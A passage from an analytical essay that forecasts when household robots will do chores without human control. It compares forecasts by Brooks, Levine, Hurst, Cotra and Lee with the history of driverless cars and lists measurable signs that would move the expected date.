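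Brooks changed his rule for judging the 50-city prediction in the summer of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he decided to accept services with remote help, "since the world has changed out from under me", and declared the prediction correct about eighteen months early. If he applied the same rule to the San Francisco service, his 2032 date would be wrong.

Calling the 50-city prediction early was also riskier than it looked. Brooks expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and couldn't see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. But Compton reported that Waymo had fourteen by early September, and Popa (2026) covers the fifteenth in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*. Waymo has tripled its cities in a year, and would have to slightly more than triple them again in 2027 to reach 50. The count also depends on what counts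 as a city. Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale are among the 100 biggest US cities, but Waymo counts them as part of Phoenix. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

His forecast about Tesla failed sooner. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Tesla put that car, the Cybercab, into its Austin service eight months later, in September, though the service is still small.

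Brooks has a commercial interest too. He co-founded Robust AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, and he points out that these robots, unlike Waymo's cars, have no remote operators. The comparison is slightly unfair, since anyone in the warehouse can take hold of a robot and redirect it.

### What Waymo gets right about its own plans

Waymo's recent forecasts have been more accurate than the industry's promises of ten years ago, but mainly for things it controls. It promised to start service in five more American cities in 2026 and had done so in all five by the end of February, beginning with Miami in January, according to EVMagz. But it now looks unable to meet its target of a million rides a week by the end of the year, which it repeated in February.

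Waymo's timetable for London fared worse. Popa reports that the company planned a passenger pilot in April 2026 and a commercial service in September. By late August it had none of the three approvals it needed, and Transport for London's strategy director had said in July that she didn't think there was a rush to produce guidelines.

A maker of household robots can likewise decide when to ship a robot, but insurers, regulators and nervous parents will affect how many households let one work unsupervised.

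### What counts as success for a household robot

Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to change, as that of "self-driving car" did. He thinks the successful ones will have wheels instead of feet and simple grippers instead of hands, and that people will still call them humanoids. If he is right, two people could look at the same robot in 2032 and disagree about whether a forecast had come true, so the table states what each forecaster is predicting. The last two rows come from a debate between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, about a milestone much harder than housework.

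| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Levine, September 2025 | Median of 2030 | A robot runs a house without human control | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No earlier than 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one | A robot on sale can get around almost any American home | Co-founded iRobot and Robust AI |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Beyond 2036 | Robot hands in use remain "pathetic" beside human ones | As above |
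| Jonathan Hurst, December 2026 | 2046 to 2056 | Robots do the chores in people's houses | Co-founded Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids to warehouses |
| Ajeya Cotra | More likely than not within 10 years | AI and robots could keep running and growing if all humans died | Works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI |
| Timothy B. Lee | Median of 50 years | The same | Writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* |

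Levine's goal is demanding, since the robot would have to keep up a household's routine for months after hearing it once. He first said only that this would take "single-digit" years, and agreed to five after Patel kept narrowing the range. He also said single digits were reasonable if "we're a bit lucky and everything kind of goes as planned". A median should allow for bad luck as well, so his real median may be later than 2030.

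In the same interview, he said he hoped that within one or two years (by September 2027) a robot would be out in the world doing something that people really wanted done. Robots folding towels in a commercial laundry arguably do this already, but they came from another company, and Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in October 2026.

Brooks's forecast about hands is much harder to get wrong. It compares robot hands with human ones, so even a very useful household robot might not disprove it. A robot could fold all of a family's laundry with hands that he would still call pathetic. Brooks made the forecast in a single sentence on dexterity in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, and added in January 2026 that robots might improve markedly and still fall short.

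His older prediction about robots getting around a home is a better test. In the summer of 2026 he said no laboratory had demonstrated this, because companies filmed their humanoids on what were effectively film sets, with wide walkways and nobody around. Figure's test in 30 rented homes partly addresses that complaint, but it didn't show that the robots could manage stairs and narrow gaps in a home full of people.

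Hurst gave his forecast of 20 to 30 years for home robots on a conference panel on 7 December 2026. Shao reports that Hurst also expected robots to need time before they could touch people safely in settings where insurers could assess the risk and regulators were comfortable. A distant date for homes does Agility no harm, and it encourages customers and investors to think about warehouses first. But few people know more than Hurst about how humanoids break down in daily use.

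Robot company leaders disagree with each other more than car executives did in 2016. Brooks quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the home-robot company Weave Robotics, comparing today's humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that became one of Apple's best-known failures. Brooks also cites the head of another humanoid company, who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If makers built 10,000 humanoids in 2026, they would have to increase production almost sixfold every year to reach that number, and every robot would have to go to an American home.

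### The dispute between Cotra and Lee

Cotra and Lee's milestone includes mining, making computer chips and repairing power stations, so neither of their dates is a forecast of when robots will do housework. Their reasons are still relevant to household robots. Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than their bodies do, as it did with driverless cars, and that AI will improve quickly. Factories already make humanoids by the thousand, so better software could put many of them to use at once.

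Lee replies that a robot also has to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. If an elbow motor wears out every week, good software won't make the robot worth having. He adds that putting hundreds of millions of humanoids to work would take 10 to 20 years after somebody builds one with human-like abilities.

Lee learned some of this from his own mistaken forecast. About six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots at a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most towns still have no delivery robots. He isn't sure exactly why, but suspects a mixture of engineering work, maintenance costs and thin profits.

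Lee and Cotra could be much closer on housework than the gap between 10 and 50 years suggests. Lee's forecast is consistent with robots doing laundry in a million homes long before they could run a chip factory. Cotra's forecast is harder to translate into one about housework, because she thinks AI might also become self-sufficient by inventing something other than ordinary robots, which wouldn't necessarily be good at housework.

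### An estimate from the history of driving

The record of driverless cars can also be used to estimate directly when household robots will succeed. Success here means the household equivalent of Waymo's 2020 service in Phoenix. Robots would do a few chores, such as folding laundry and picking up toys, for ordinary paying customers, with nobody controlling the robots or standing by to take over. This standard is much lower than Levine's.

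The simplest method is to take the time that driving needed and add it to a milestone for household robots.

| Starting point for driving | Years to 2020 | Added to the PR2's towels (2010) | Added to π0.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's project, 2009 | 11 | 2021 | 2036 |
| DARPA's Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | 2023 | 2038 |
| Long motorway drives, 1995 | 25 | 2035 | 2050 |

The same method gives six dates spread over 29 years, depending on the starting point, so a forecaster can get an early or a late date by choosing where to start. Two of the six dates have already passed without any such service.

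The car and robot milestones in each pair should at least be at a similar stage. In 2010 the PR2 could do one narrow job slowly under easy conditions, much like the cars of 1995 that could keep to a motorway lane. That pairing gives a forecast of 2035 for household robots. In 2025 π0.5 did several jobs in homes it had never seen, with many failures. This is closest to the 2007 Urban Challenge and gives 2038. Google's start in 2009 should be paired with the founding of Physical Intelligence in 2024, because each was the beginning of a company's project. That pairing also gives 2035.

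These dates agree quite well, but they aren't independent evidence. Driving took 12 years to get from the motorway drives to the Urban Challenge, and household robots took 15 years to get from the PR2 to π0.5, so the first two pairings had to give dates three years apart. They amount to a single estimate of about 2036, because both are based on the same history.

Waymo's 11 years already include a narrow start, in mapped suburbs with good weather, so starting a household robot on only one or two chores does not seem a reason to expect an earlier date. Most of a household robot's mistakes are harmless, which is an advantage, but it also has to grasp things, which took much longer than carrying in warehouses. It seems fairest to assume that these two differences cancel out, although a robot that only picked up toys might justify an earlier forecast.

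**Remote help** shouldn't change the estimate either, because Waymo had remote assistants in 2020. Allowing operators to steer the robots would make the date roughly now, as 1X's NEO shows, but that is teleoperation rather than autonomy.

**Faster AI progress** is the best reason to expect an earlier date, since better machine learning already saved the later robotaxi companies a few years. AI systems can now also do part of the research, such as writing training code, designing experiments and building simulations. But they can't shorten physical tests, such as running a robot's arm until it wears out or having the robot fold 10,000 real shirts.

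If a share p of the work has to happen physically, and AI makes everything else k times faster, the remaining time is multiplied by

p + (1 − p)/k

Suppose the full speed-up begins in 2027, when two of the 11 years since π0.5 have passed and nine remain, and that k is 5:

| Share of the work that is physical | Nine years become | First service |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 years | 2030 |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 2032 |
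| 80% | 7.6 years | 2035 |

The share of the work that is physical matters more than the speed of the AI. If half of the work is physical, even an infinitely fast AI researcher would bring the service forward by only about another year, because 4.5 years of physical work would remain. Nobody has measured this share for household robots. Coaching robots by voice and training them on videos of people reduce it, while repairs and trials in real homes keep it high.

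If half of the work is physical, the service would arrive in about 2032. This estimate is very uncertain, and halving or doubling the total wait from 2025 gives a range of 2029 to 2040. Christiano's forecast was off by less than a factor of two, and Musk's was off by much more.

Running a whole house would take longer. Waymo took about six years to expand from Phoenix to fifteen cities, and its cars did the same job in each. A housekeeping robot would have to spread to new homes and also learn dozens of new chores, which suggests the late 2030s or the 2040s. Levine's forecast of 2030 therefore looks too early for running a house, though a robot might do a few chores alone by then. Hurst's forecast of 2046 to 2056 looks too late for the first few chores but believable for most chores in most homes.

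### Signs that should move the date

The most useful number would be how many hours robots work in unfamiliar homes before a person has to step in. No company regularly publishes this number, but Figure's 30-home test allows a rough first estimate. If each chore takes ten minutes, a 56% success rate means about one failure every 23 minutes of work.

If a household has two hours of chores a day and tolerates one failure a week, the robot would have to work for 14 hours between failures. Failures would have to become about 37 times rarer, an improvement of roughly 1.6 nines. Andrej Karpathy's guess for Tesla was about one nine every two years. At that pace, household robots would reach this reliability in a little over three years, around the end of 2029. This estimate is somewhat earlier than the one from the history of driving, partly because it covers only three chores and leaves out cost,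 durability and safety.

It also gives a test for 2027. At one nine every two years, Figure's robots would fail in about 14% of trials if the company repeated the test under the same rules a year later. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements:

| Sign | Late 2026 | Would bring the date forward | Would push it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in unfamiliar homes, with every trial counted | 44% in Figure's test | Under 5% by September 2027 | Still over 30% by then |
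| Robots per remote worker | About one when an operator steers | Ten or more | Still about one at the end of 2028 |
| Teaching a new chore | The maker's researchers coach the robot, then retrain it | Owners explain the chore once | Each chore still needs hours of teleoperation |
| Working time between repairs | Makers publish little | Over 1,000 hours | A repair every few weeks |
| Homes with young children | 1X keeps them out of its NEO tests | Makers accept them and insurers cover them | Still excluded in 2030 |

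The first row would be far more convincing if outsiders chose the homes and ran the trials. Figure chose the homes and wrote the rules itself, and a company that expects a poor result can decide not to repeat the test.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how the robots themselves develop. Cotra wants to see graphs of improvements in robot hands and the number of humanoids built, and she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would also look at cost and repairs. He thinks a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor.

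The number of humanoids is a weaker sign of progress in housework, because laboratories and entertainers also buy them and the first good household robot may well have wheels. Sales to households are also weak evidence if the robots rely on human operators. An offer to refund every chore the robot fails to finish alone would be more informative, since a maker of unreliable robots couldn't afford it.
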